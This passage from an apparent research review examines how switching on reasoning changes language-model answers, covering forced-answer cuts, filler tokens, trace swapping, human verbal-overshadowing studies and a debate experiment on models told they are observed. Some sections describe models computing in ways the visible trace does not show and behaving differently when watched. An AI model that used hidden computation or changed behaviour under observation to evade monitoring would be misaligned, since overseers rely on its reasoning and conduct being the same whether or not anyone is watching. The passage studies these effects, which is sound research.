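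That name goes a little beyond the evidence. A forced answer shows what the model does when a tester interrupts it, which need not be a view it held then. Kou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as an intervention, not a readout of a hidden interpretation. They report that 67.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's traces on "some" gave a pragmatic answer at an early cut and a literal one at the end. But a trace counts if any of up to eight cuts gives a pragmatic answer. If each of eight cuts had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving one at random, 57 per cent of traces would qualify. The average curve does not have this problem, so it is better evidence.

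Missing answers can also distort the method's results. Qwen3.5-9B often gave no valid answer when its traces were cut, so Kou and colleagues had to drop 1,163 of its 1,800 traces on "some". The remaining third may not be typical of the full set.

Caldarella and colleagues used a similar method on questions with correct answers, most of them about images. They cut traces at line breaks and added the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" before requesting the answer. If each run had stopped at its first correct answer, average accuracy would have been nearly ten points higher than with full reasoning, because models sometimes reached a correct answer and then changed to a wrong one. In practice, nobody could stop there without already knowing the answer, and a long trace gives a model many chances to guess correctly. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models abandoned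 correct answers more often on free-form questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), where guessing is easier. That difference counts against pure guessing, though the free-form questions may also have been harder.

### When the answer format changes the result

In the main test, "yes" was always the pragmatic answer. If reasoning made a model more inclined to say "yes" or "no" in general, it would appear to change how the model read "some". To check for this, Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence to see how often the model still said "yes". They also reworded the question to ask whether the second statement was still open, which made "no" the pragmatic answer. In another check, they replaced "yes" and "no" with three options: the second statement must be true, may be true or false, or must be false.

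Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why the checks were necessary, because most of its apparent gain from reasoning was a tendency to say yes. When the options were yes and no, reasoning made its answers more pragmatic. With three options, reasoning reduced its pragmatic answers across the logical words by 9.7 points, and with the reworded question it reduced them by 13.0. Reasoning also made the model say yes 7.9 points more often when there was no speaker's sentence to interpret.

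GPT-5's result is more secure. Reasoning also made it say yes more often when the speaker's sentence was left out, by 26.9 points. That should have made it look more pragmatic in the main test, but it became more literal, both there and with three options. Kou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4 only in the yes-or-no format, so its shift toward pragmatic answers may have the same explanation as Claude's.

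The checks weaken the result for Qwen3-8B, although it is the model with the most detailed data. On the reworded question, reasoning raised its pragmatic answers by 22.7 points from almost none. Reasoning therefore made it answer "no" more often in both wordings, which could account for part of the main effect. With three options, its pragmatic readings of "some" still fell by 34.0 points. But in that format the model is asked whether one sentence follows from another, which is a more logical question than what a speaker believes. The other models are better evidence of a general shift. Of 24 models tested with three options, 21 became more literal on at least one word, and gpt-oss-20b became more literal on "some" even when the question was reworded.

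### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues registered their hypotheses before the main runs, and several failed. One that failed was that pragmatic inference takes effort, so more reasoning should produce more of it. The opposite prediction, that reasoning would cancel implicatures, did better but missed one of its criteria. It held for "some" and "or" separately, but an overall score that also included words such as "can" and "must" rose by only 0.5 points in Qwen3-14B. The count of 30 models in 40 comes from a separate rule, which the researchers fixed before running the full set of models. That count is strong evidence about "some" and "or", but it doesn't show that the broader prediction was right.

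The researchers also expected the largest models to become more pragmatic with reasoning, but this did not happen. They predicted that words such as "technically" would appear in the trace just before the reading changed. The words did so in only 20.6 per cent of the traces where the reading changed, so a reader looking for them would have missed most of the changes. They were also as common in traces where the reading did not change. The researchers made four attempts to correct the shift towards literal readings by altering or retraining the reasoning, but none met the standards they had set.

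### Extra computation or useful content

Switching reasoning on gives a model both more information and more computation. To separate these effects, researchers add text with no useful content, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) report in *Reading Between the Dots* that an early test of this kind, in 2023, found no benefit, but they found large gains in newer models. Meaningless filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent when the model had to answer without writing any working. It raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model given a forced empty reasoning block, from 31 to 46 per cent. Counting sequences and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question did not help.

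The model was using the dots to calculate. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from its internal activity at those positions. When they copied that activity from one problem into another, the answer to the second problem changed in about 35 per cent of cases, usually to a wrong answer and occasionally to the first problem's answer. The activity looked like the model's ordinary calculation spread over more positions, rather than a written solution in which each step builds on the last.

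Filler is still an imperfect control for computation. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in computer code. In Qwen3-235B, every kind helped with counting and none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm with no examples in the prompt helped the most with ten. Some of the benefit on multiplication remained even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, so that benefit could not have come from extra computation on the question. Adding tokens also changes the position of the answer and how the model distributes its attention.

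Filler can also disrupt the answer. Qwen3.5-397B normally got about 90 per cent of the multiplications right, but it got almost none right when the filler was a list of animals or colours, because it wrote at length instead of using its short answer format. A tester who looked only at the scores might conclude that the extra computation had harmed the model's arithmetic.

Padding helped much less in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. Across six models, adding irrelevant prose to a short solution changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, while a fuller wording of about the same length raised it by 2 to 25. This is compatible with the results with dots, because the padded prompts already contained written reasoning, whereas Brauer's models had none and may have had more to gain from extra positions. To find out whether reasoning helps through its content, a tester should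 therefore compare no reasoning, real reasoning, and filler of the same length.

Comparing a model's short traces with its long ones is a poor substitute, because models write more when they have difficulty with a problem. In the same paper, longer traces from Qwen3-4B were more often wrong. When the researchers paired traces that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the difference in accuracy almost disappeared for most reasoning models.

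Paraphrasing changes the wording of a trace but keeps its content. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes a procedure in which another model rewrites the first half of a trace and the original model continues from there. If the answers stay the same, the exact wording probably didn't matter. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because the cause may be an accidental change in meaning or the unfamiliar text. In a pilot test, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compared 335 longer rewrites with what the model would have written itself, and all of them failed at the first token.

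Replacing a trace changes the content of the reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave two versions of a model, one from earlier in training and one from later, each other's reasoning on calculation problems. Both versions got more problems right with the later version's completed traces than with the earlier version's, by 7 percentage points for the earlier version and 4 for the later. The content clearly affected accuracy, but did not always improve it. Without any supplied reasoning, the versions had scored 99 and 98 per cent, and on ten problems both were right by themselves although the earlier version's trace ended in a wrong answer.

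A supplied trace can change a model's answer through its last line alone. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) kept correct working but changed the final sentence to state a wrong answer. Mistral-7B followed the wrong answer 98 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 48 per cent. Testers should remove any statement of the answer before swapping traces, or they may measure copying instead of reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single steps with unrelated text from other traces, and the loss of accuracy depended on which step it replaced.

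A smaller intervention is to add one sentence to the reasoning and let the model continue. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three models and took 100 samples per question to measure how often an expected item disappeared from the answer. Kou and colleagues similarly compared three opening sentences. When Qwen3-32B's reasoning began with a sentence about what the speaker meant to convey, 29.5 per cent of its readings of "some" were pragmatic, compared with 10.3 per cent for a sentence about careful reasoning and 9.0 per cent for one about strict logic. Since the sentences were equally long, the difference must come from their content, though this was a preliminary experiment with few items.

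Traces can also be replaced during training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on traces from unrelated problems. The models still correctly answered 82 per cent of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid trace, so they must have found the answers some other way, perhaps through computation that the text didn't show. This doesn't mean that ordinary traces have no effect, because training on mismatched traces encourages a model to ignore them.

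### A weakness that reasoning did not correct

Reasoning can also leave a model's answer largely unchanged. Pradhan and Goley had models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then give their own estimate. In one version, an analyst used data from 2,400 accounts to estimate 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 72 to 78. In another, the interval was 74.97 to 75.03, which is impossibly narrow for a sample that size.

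They measured the analyst's influence with an index:

index = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the others. If the others average 46 and the model's estimate is 66, the index is 20/29, or about 0.69. The index is 0 when the model's estimate equals the average of the others and 1 when it equals the analyst's.

Pradhan and Goley ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. They left out OLMo because its reasoning and ordinary versions have different weights. Their response format asked for the estimate first and an explanation second, which gave the models little chance to reason visibly before answering. For all four models, with reasoning on or off, the index for impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the index for valid ones. Reasoning changed how much weight the models gave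 to a description of the analyst's method, especially in Qwen, but it didn't make them noticeably better at rejecting impossible statistics.

When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review, all four identified the impossible interval at least 95 per cent of the time. In some traces from the main task with reasoning on, the model noted that the interval was suspicious but relied on the analyst anyway.

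The figure of 0.03 is an average over three scenarios and may hide some benefit from reasoning. In the marketing scenario, the models rarely recognised the flaw even when reviewing the claim alone, so reasoning had little chance to help. In the customer scenario, with reasoning on, the analyst accounted for 66 per cent of the sources' total influence on Sonnet when the statistics were valid and 44 per cent when they were impossible. In the disease scenario, the figures were 84 and 88 per cent. Sonnet apparently discounted the bad statistics in the customer scenario but not in the disease scenario. Pradhan and Goley did not compare reasoning on and off separately for each scenario, so reasoning may have helped where the flaw was easiest to see.

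## Choosing tasks on which verbal reasoning may help or harm

An overall score can hide opposite effects on different tasks, as it did when students in a study by Russo and colleagues thought aloud and got more gambles right but fewer sums. A tester can detect such effects by choosing several tasks, predicting how reasoning will affect each, and reporting the results separately.

Predicting that reasoning will help on some tasks and harm on others also makes it easier to identify the cause of a change. If reasoning lowers every score by about the same amount, the tester should suspect the answer format or a limit on output length. If reasoning fails to improve long multiplication, where it almost certainly should help, the switch may not be working. For decades, psychologists have been finding tasks that people do worse when they put things into words. Their results are a good source of candidates,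 though some of the effects were smaller when the studies were repeated.

### Describing a face before recognising it

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes writing a description of the robber, while others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Of the people who had described him, 38 per cent succeeded, compared with 64 per cent of the others.

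The two psychologists called this effect verbal overshadowing. People are very good at recognising faces but poor at saying how they do it. Writing a description of a face may draw their attention to the features they can put into words, at the expense of the rest of what they remember. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) reports that, in the same research, describing a colour also harmed people's memory of it, while describing a spoken statement slightly improved their memory of the statement.

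Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the face experiment in many laboratories. Their first protocol mistakenly had participants describe the robber straight after the video, before the 20-minute delay rather than after it. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber in this order lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 7.2). One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 laboratories then ran the experiment in the original order. The loss was then 16.3 points (95 per cent interval 12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found a reduction.

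The effect is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing. Changing the order altered the delays both before and after the description, so the experiments can't show which delay matters. A single study can also easily miss a small effect. In the first experiment, every laboratory's own interval for the effect included zero, and only the combined data showed the loss.

Some of the loss may come from caution rather than poorer memory. People were allowed to say that the robber was not in the line-up. Among those who failed to pick him, the people who had described him were less likely to pick someone else, by about 12 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. The robber was in every line-up, so reluctance to choose anyone could only lower the score. If some line-ups had left him out, the same reluctance would have prevented errors. *Why do words hurt* gives a change in people's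 criteria for recognition as one of three possible explanations for verbal overshadowing.

Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity*, replied that these experiments did not test thinking aloud. The experimenters told people to describe each facial feature in as much detail as possible and to keep going for the full five minutes. They asked for a particular kind of content, whereas thinking aloud lets people voice whatever thoughts they have. The reply is convincing for faces, because someone who has just watched a robbery would not normally spend five minutes listing the parts of the robber's face.

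Wilson and Schooler had people taste and rate strawberry jams. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed much less with expert tasters than those who simply rated the jams. The first group's ratings closely followed their written reasons, which suggests that being asked for reasons had changed what they based their judgments on.

### Insight problems

An insight problem is one that people know enough to solve but usually get stuck on until they see it differently. In one example, a man dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The answer is that the doctor is the boy's mother. Schooler and colleagues suspected that people find such answers through memory processes they cannot report, and that talking would interfere with these processes.

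In the first experiment, students had to stop two minutes into each problem and either write down how they had been trying to solve it or do a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 45.8 per cent for the crossword group. The break itself might have helped the crossword group, so a second experiment, with 123 students, added a group that worked without interruption. This group solved 51.2 per cent, the crossword group 47.5 per cent and the writing group 37.3 per cent. The crossword break had therefore not helped, and writing about their strategies had apparently made students less successful.

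Ericsson's reply applies to both experiments, because the researchers asked specifically for approaches and strategies. It doesn't apply to the next two, in which Schooler and colleagues told people to say "whatever crosses your mind" and not to plan what to say, and prompted anyone who was silent for more than 15 seconds. This is close to the procedure that Ericsson and Simon recommend. Yet in the third experiment, with 40 students, talking lowered performance on three insight problems and made almost no difference to performance on three ordinary logical problems. In the fourth, the solution rate for insight problems was 35 percentage points lower among students who talked than among silent students, while the rates for ordinary problems differed by less than two points.

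The ordinary problems were at least as hard as the insight problems, so a general shortage of mental capacity is an unlikely explanation. But another result from the fourth experiment fits the theory less well. Some students also received a hint that they might be stuck in one way of thinking and should try another. Among these students, talking lowered performance by 22 points on insight problems and by 29 on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that the hint led people to treat ordinary problems as if they might need insight. If so, the harm depends on how someone approaches a problem, which a tester can't easily know beforehand.

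Ericsson and Simon raised a narrower objection to these two experiments, which Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty describe in *Verbalization and problem solving*. The instructions mentioned "anything you read", which could have prompted people to reread the question and become more attached to their first interpretation. Fleck and Weisberg added that the students had little practice in thinking aloud, and none on an insight problem. Either objection could be right, but a critic needs evidence that the talking group reread or explained itself more.

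Failed replications are stronger evidence against the result. Fleck and Weisberg found no effect on one insight problem with 34 people thinking aloud and 18 working silently. Weisberg found none on three problems with 55 people in each group. Gilhooly and colleagues noticed that at least two of the three insight problems in the 1993 experiments were spatial, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, while the ordinary problems were mostly verbal. They gave 32 problems to 80 students, half of whom thought aloud. The set had eight problems of each type: spatial insight, verbal insight, spatial ordinary and verbal ordinary.

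| Type of problem | Problems on which the talking group solved fewer |
|---|---|
| Verbal insight | 2 of 8 |
| Spatial insight | 7 of 8 |
| Verbal, no insight needed | 1 of 8 |
| Spatial, no insight needed | 7 of 8 |

Talking seems to have hurt performance on spatial problems whether or not they needed insight. The evidence is modest, because the same 80 students did every problem and few of the differences were statistically significant on their own. The procedure also lists a reminder to "explain what you are thinking and why", which would have been a Level 3 request if the talking group received it. Another possible explanation is that putting images into words slowed students down, so they left more spatial problems unsolved at the four-minute limit.

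Even Schooler reported in *Turning the Lens* (Schooler, 2014) that he found the effect on insight harder to obtain after the first studies. In *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, Nkenguruke (2026) found that neither thinking aloud nor explaining significantly changed solution rates, though only 28 people took part. A tester could include insight problems, but the human evidence no longer justifies confidently predicting that verbalizing will harm performance on them.

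Older adults in Fox and Charness's research did better on Raven's matrices, a visual task, when they thought aloud, but younger adults did not. This is evidence against a rule that talking harms all visual tasks, and predictions may also need to differ from one model to another.

### Six tasks adapted for models

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used this literature to look for tasks on which reasoning harms models. They chose six kinds of task on which verbal thinking makes people perform worse, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first. They expected reasoning to harm models only where the cause of the harm in people would also apply to models. Models might share the limits of language, for example, but not a person's small working memory.

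In most of the human studies behind the six tasks, participants described, explained or deliberated rather than simply thinking aloud. Ericsson's reply therefore defends his own method but not the prompts that testers give to models, since "Please reason about your answer" is a request for an argument.

Reasoning usually harmed performance on three of the tasks. The first was learning an artificial grammar, which is a network of points joined by arrows, each marked with a letter. Any path from the start to the end spells a valid string. People who see enough strings can often tell valid from invalid ones without being able to say how. Liu and colleagues gave models 15 valid strings and asked whether a new one followed the same rules. They used 100 grammars and 4,400 test strings, and made half of the test strings invalid by changing one letter.

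In the second task, models saw a computer-generated face and had to pick out the same person from five other faces. All the faces in a problem fitted the same description, including age, hair and eye colour. In the third task, models had up to 15 passes, with feedback, to learn which of two classes each of ten vehicles belonged to. One feature, such as being suited to a cold climate, indicated the right class 80 per cent of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly.

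| Model | Letter strings, direct and with reasoning | Faces, direct and with reasoning | Passes needed to learn the vehicles, direct and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% and 64.4% | 64.0% and 51.2% | 2.9 and 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% and 62.7% | 44.0% and 29.6% | 2.4 and 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% and 67.7% | 97.8% and 94.8% | 2.3 and 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% and 62.0% | 66.0% and 54.6% | Not tested |

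The largest drop the paper reports, 36.3 points on the letter strings, is not in this table because it compares two different models. On a subset of 440 strings, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7 per cent right, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94.0. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o for comparison because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, but the models' different training could account for part of the gap. When GPT-4o itself reasoned about the same strings, its accuracy fell by 31.5 points. Its fall of 23.1 points on all 4,400 strings is a better estimate of the effect of reasoning, since the subset came from only ten grammars.

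In one trace, GPT-4o relied on a false rule that was simple and easy to state. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters and rejected a valid string because it had six, although nine of the 15 examples had only five or six. Telling the model to look for pairs of neighbouring letters, a better method for this task, raised its accuracy only to 68.4 per cent. With the simplest grammars, accuracy was 100 per cent in both conditions, so the task was too easy to reveal a difference.

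The vehicle task provides the clearest evidence about the cause. With reasoning, GPT-4o did better on the first pass, when it could only guess, but then levelled off at about eight vehicles in ten, the number that fitted the general pattern. The right answers from earlier passes were still in the conversation, and the model soon used them when it answered directly. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate and check for a match, it got every vehicle right on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning. The harm therefore came from the reasoning model's choice to look for a general rule instead of looking up the answer, and not from writing in itself.

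The face results are harder to explain. People in the original experiment had to remember a face, but the models still had access to the first picture. If reasoning lowers accuracy because words cannot distinguish faces that share a description, it should lower it less when the descriptions differ. Liu and colleagues tested 100 sets of faces with differing descriptions, and reasoning reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 61 to 32 per cent, a larger drop than when the descriptions were the same. They took this as evidence that the effect generalises. It also suggests that the shared description was not the main cause.

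### Tasks on which people and models differed

On the other three tasks, reasoning had mixed effects, and Liu and colleagues explained each by a difference between people and models.

One task was to judge whether two statements could both be true, for example "If A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". People become worse at noticing the contradiction if they first explain how both could hold. But reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 per cent on one set of statements and Llama 3.1 70B's from 55.6 to 81.6. Liu and colleagues point out that models are trained on a great deal of formal logic, while the people in the original study had no training in it. That doesn't explain why reasoning lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 73.2 to 68.2 per cent and Claude 3 Opus's from 62.7 to 58.8.

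Another task showed two cups of different shapes and asked how much water one needed for both to spill at the same angle. People do better if they imagine tilting the cups than if they reason in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because models have no experience of movement to draw on. But the models got only 31 to 42 per cent right, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so reasoning had little room to lower their scores. With 100 problems, the test could also have missed a moderate effect.

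The last task was to choose the best of four flats from long lists of good and bad features. In the human experiment, people saw 48 statements for four seconds each, and those who deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. Models were given more than six times as many statements but could refer back to all of them. When the best flat was much better than the others, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81 to 95 per cent and GPT-4o's from 80 to 87. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell, largely because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

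These explanations are plausible, but some similarity or difference between people and models could explain almost any result afterwards. Liu and colleagues did check their method of choosing tasks by comparing their 50 results with random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of reasoning and direct answers. None of the 100,000 samples had as large an average drop. However, the 50 results come from only six tasks, and failures by several models on the same task are not independent evidence for the method.

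### Results from 2026

Newer studies have also found losses from reasoning, though some of the largest are less certain than they appear. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 70.5 to 64.8 per cent on a set of questions about conversations, but raised it from 67.4 to 72.9 on a broader set. On a third set, with nested questions about what one person thinks another believes, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.8 to 48.1 per cent but raised Qwen3-32B's from 58.6 to 68.0. On the same questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 at its highest.

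Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning makes models fail. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which may have cut off long traces before the model answered. They report that DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning earlier and making it answer raised its score on the nested questions to 70.6 per cent. The gain could mean that shorter reasoning is better, or only that the model had room to answer. A tester could find out which by raising the limit.

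On commonsense questions, the average effect of reasoning can hide differences between categories, but a tester can also easily find such differences by chance. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked models 100 questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car across the street. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on simple physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word or phrase and gained 33.3 on questions about social intent.

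Each category had five questions. The paper reports that each model answered every question ten times, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three times. A change of 26.7 points corresponds to four more wrong answers out of 15, and is not possible with 50 answers. With 20 categories and two models, a few differences of that size could easily be noise. They justify writing more questions of those kinds before predicting a loss.

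The best-supported recent case of reasoning reducing accuracy comes from a very simple task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-27B could recognise palindromes, strings of letters that read the same in both directions. With four examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered accuracy on 800 strings from 95.2 to 88.6 per cent, and the difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the loss came from palindromes that the model failed to recognise. With no examples in the prompt, reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 per cent.

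Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds variation that distorts answers on easy tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the task was just as easy without the examples. Reasoning also made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the tasks where the model was already close to perfect. The effect of reasoning can therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, even when the questions stay the same.

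### A set of tasks and predictions

The table below lists ten tasks for comparing a model with its reasoning off and on. The predictions are inferences from these studies and from how models use their reasoning traces. Each task has a companion version that changes one thing to help the tester find out why a prediction succeeded or failed.

| Task | Predicted effect of reasoning | Companion version |
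|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers too large for the model to manage directly | Large gain | Multiplying by 1,000, with little or no gain |
| Recalling a single obscure fact | Little or no change | A question that combines three such facts, with a gain |
| Judging strings from an artificial grammar | Loss | The same strings with the rules in the prompt, with a gain |
| Learning classes that have exceptions | Gain on the first pass, loss on later ones | An instruction to look up the identifying feature, with no loss |
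| Matching faces that share a description | Loss, with low confidence | Faces that words can distinguish, with a smaller loss if words are the problem |
| Choosing a flat from hundreds of statements | Gain | A tight limit on the trace, with a smaller gain |
| Solving unfamiliar spatial puzzles | Small loss or none, with low confidence | Verbal puzzles of equal difficulty, with no loss |
| Answering questions about nested beliefs | No firm prediction | A much higher output limit, to detect unfinished answers |
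| Recognising palindromes | Gain without examples, loss with four, with low confidence | The same strings with one example |
| Interpreting "some" | More literal readings in most models | A reworded question that makes "no" the pragmatic answer |

The tester should first run the tasks with reasoning off and adjust their difficulty until the model gets between 50 and 90 per cent right, as Russo and colleagues did with people. This doesn't apply to the task on "some", which has no correct answer. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, so newer ones may need longer lists or more complex grammars. The puzzles should also be new. Models averaged 95 per cent on Tang's questions about growth, perhaps because their training data included the well-known puzzle about lilies that double every day, which Gilhooly and colleagues used with people.

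## Separating the effect of being observed from the effect of reasoning

Suppose a model solves more problems when its prompt includes "Think step by step. A reviewer will read your reasoning." The improvement could come from the reasoning, from the mention of a reviewer, or from the combination. Psychologists have the same difficulty, because a person who thinks aloud usually has a listener.

Russo and colleagues proposed four causes of reactivity. One of them, extra motivation, comes from having a listener rather than from talking. If a listener makes people more careful, talking in an empty room should help less. Only a few experiments have tested this.

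### Talking with and without an experimenter

Davis and colleagues' 1968 Tower of Hanoi experiment varied whether participants were asked for reasons and whether the experimenter was present. It used a factorial design, with one group for each of the four combinations.

Asking people for reasons helped only on the later six-disk puzzle. The experimenter's presence helped only on the five-disk training puzzle, whether or not people had to give reasons. In a study that compared only people talking to an experimenter with people working silently alone, the training gain would have looked like an effect of talking.

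Davis and colleagues expected the request to give reasons to have a different effect when the experimenter was present, but found no sign of this. The test was weak because, as Ericsson and Simon suspect, people may have ignored an instruction they received only once. If the people left alone stopped giving reasons, they were in effect a second silent group. Anyone repeating this design with a model can at least check whether the model wrote any reasoning.

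Ali and Peebles (2013), in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, tested the effect of thinking aloud when participants weren't asked for reasons. Sixty students at the University of Huddersfield each interpreted six line graphs. One graph showed how maize yield depended on plant density and nitrogen level, and an interpretation counted as correct only if it related all three variables. The table gives each group's mean rank when all 60 students are ordered by the number of graphs they interpreted correctly. Higher ranks mean better scores, and a group that did no better or worse than the rest would average 30.5.

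| Condition | Procedure | Experimenter present | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Talked while working | Yes | 24.60 |
| Solitary | Talked while working | No | 27.00 |
| Summary | Talked while working, then explained the graph | Yes | 29.57 |
| Silent | Worked silently, then explained the graph | Yes | 40.83 |

The silent students did best. This is unlikely to be only because they explained each graph at the end, since the summary group did so too and ranked much lower. The solitary students ranked about as low as those who talked to an experimenter, so the experimenter doesn't seem to have caused the loss.

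Groups of 15 are too small to support Ali and Peebles's claim that their results "definitively demonstrate" reactivity. The overall difference between the four groups only just reached statistical significance, though the difference between the silent and think-aloud groups was clearer (*p* = .005). The paper's wording implies that neither the solitary group (*p* = .713) nor the summary group (*p* = .595) differed significantly from the silent group, but this is hard to reconcile with the ranks. The two values probably compare these groups with the think-aloud group.

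The study also has no group that worked silently and alone, so it can't show whether an experimenter's presence affects people who are not talking. The students who worked alone were recorded and presumably expected someone to listen later, so the experiment compared having a listener in the room with expecting one later. A model's reasoning trace is more like the recording, since people often read it only after the task.

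An audience may affect some people more than others. Ali and Peebles cite a study by de Vet and de Dreu in which thinking aloud in a group made people less creative, particularly those who were sensitive to others' opinions of them. The groups were much larger than the usual pair of participant and experimenter, so the effect may not occur in ordinary think-aloud sessions.

### Having to justify an answer

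Accountability is psychologists' term for the pressure to justify one's views to others. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed people how someone had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict that person's answers to 16 more. One group learned that their responses would be anonymous. A second learned, before seeing the first 16 answers, that they would have to justify their responses. A third learned this only after seeing those answers.

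The second group formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more appropriate confidence in their predictions than either of the other groups. The third group also expected to justify themselves, but learned this only after reading the evidence, and did not benefit. Wanting to make a good impression was therefore not enough to improve their judgments. Accountability seems to have helped by changing how people took in the evidence.

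Still, this does not isolate the effect of being observed. People who expect to defend a prediction may prepare reasons for it, and a request for reasons can change thinking even when nobody is watching. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability affects people's thinking and when it does not.

The timing result is relevant to the order of text in a prompt. Most language models can use only earlier text when processing each token, so a statement placed after the question cannot affect how the model first processes the question, although it can affect everything the model then writes. A tester who wants to give the statement the best chance of having an effect should put it before the question, with the control text in the same place.

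### The Hawthorne effect

Researchers often call any change caused by being studied a Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where a group of workers became more productive during a research programme between 1924 and 1933. Their managers also supervised them intensively, so observation was not the only change.

Recent reviews find that taking part in research can change behavior, but that the average effect is small or uncertain in the best studies. They measure the effect with an odds ratio, which is the odds of a behavior when people are being studied divided by the odds when they are not, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014), the overall ratio was 1.17. If half of unstudied people do something, that means about 54 per cent of studied people do it. In the randomized trials alone, the ratio was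 1.06, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.14.

Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, reviewed later studies and found the same contrast. The overall ratio was 1.41, but it was 1.80 in observational studies and 1.08 in randomized trials (95 per cent interval 0.98 to 1.19). The larger ratios may therefore be due in good part to other differences between the people being compared.

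The studies in both reviews differ so much that an average may not mean much. Some had people complete a health questionnaire, while others had someone watch clinicians at work. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that little is known about when such effects occur or why. A tester therefore can't use this research to predict how much a model's behavior will change when its prompt mentions a reader.

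### Five statements to debating models

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, gave GPT-5.2 one of five statements about observation in each of 100 sessions, with 20 sessions per statement. In each session, four copies of the model debated the question "Does artificial intelligence have consciousness?" for ten rounds.

Their main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat sat on the mat" has five different words out of six, a ratio of 0.83. For each session, they calculated how much this ratio changed from the first round to the last.

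| What the prompt told the models | Average rise in type-token ratio | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | 24.91% | 1,205 characters |
| You are being observed, recorded and evaluated (no university named) | 24.22% | 1,208 characters |
| An AI auditing system is observing, recording and evaluating you, with no humans | 22.19% | 1,201 characters |
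| Nobody is observing you, and you are isolated | 20.60% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are your audience, but they are not monitoring you | 17.74% | 1,239 characters |

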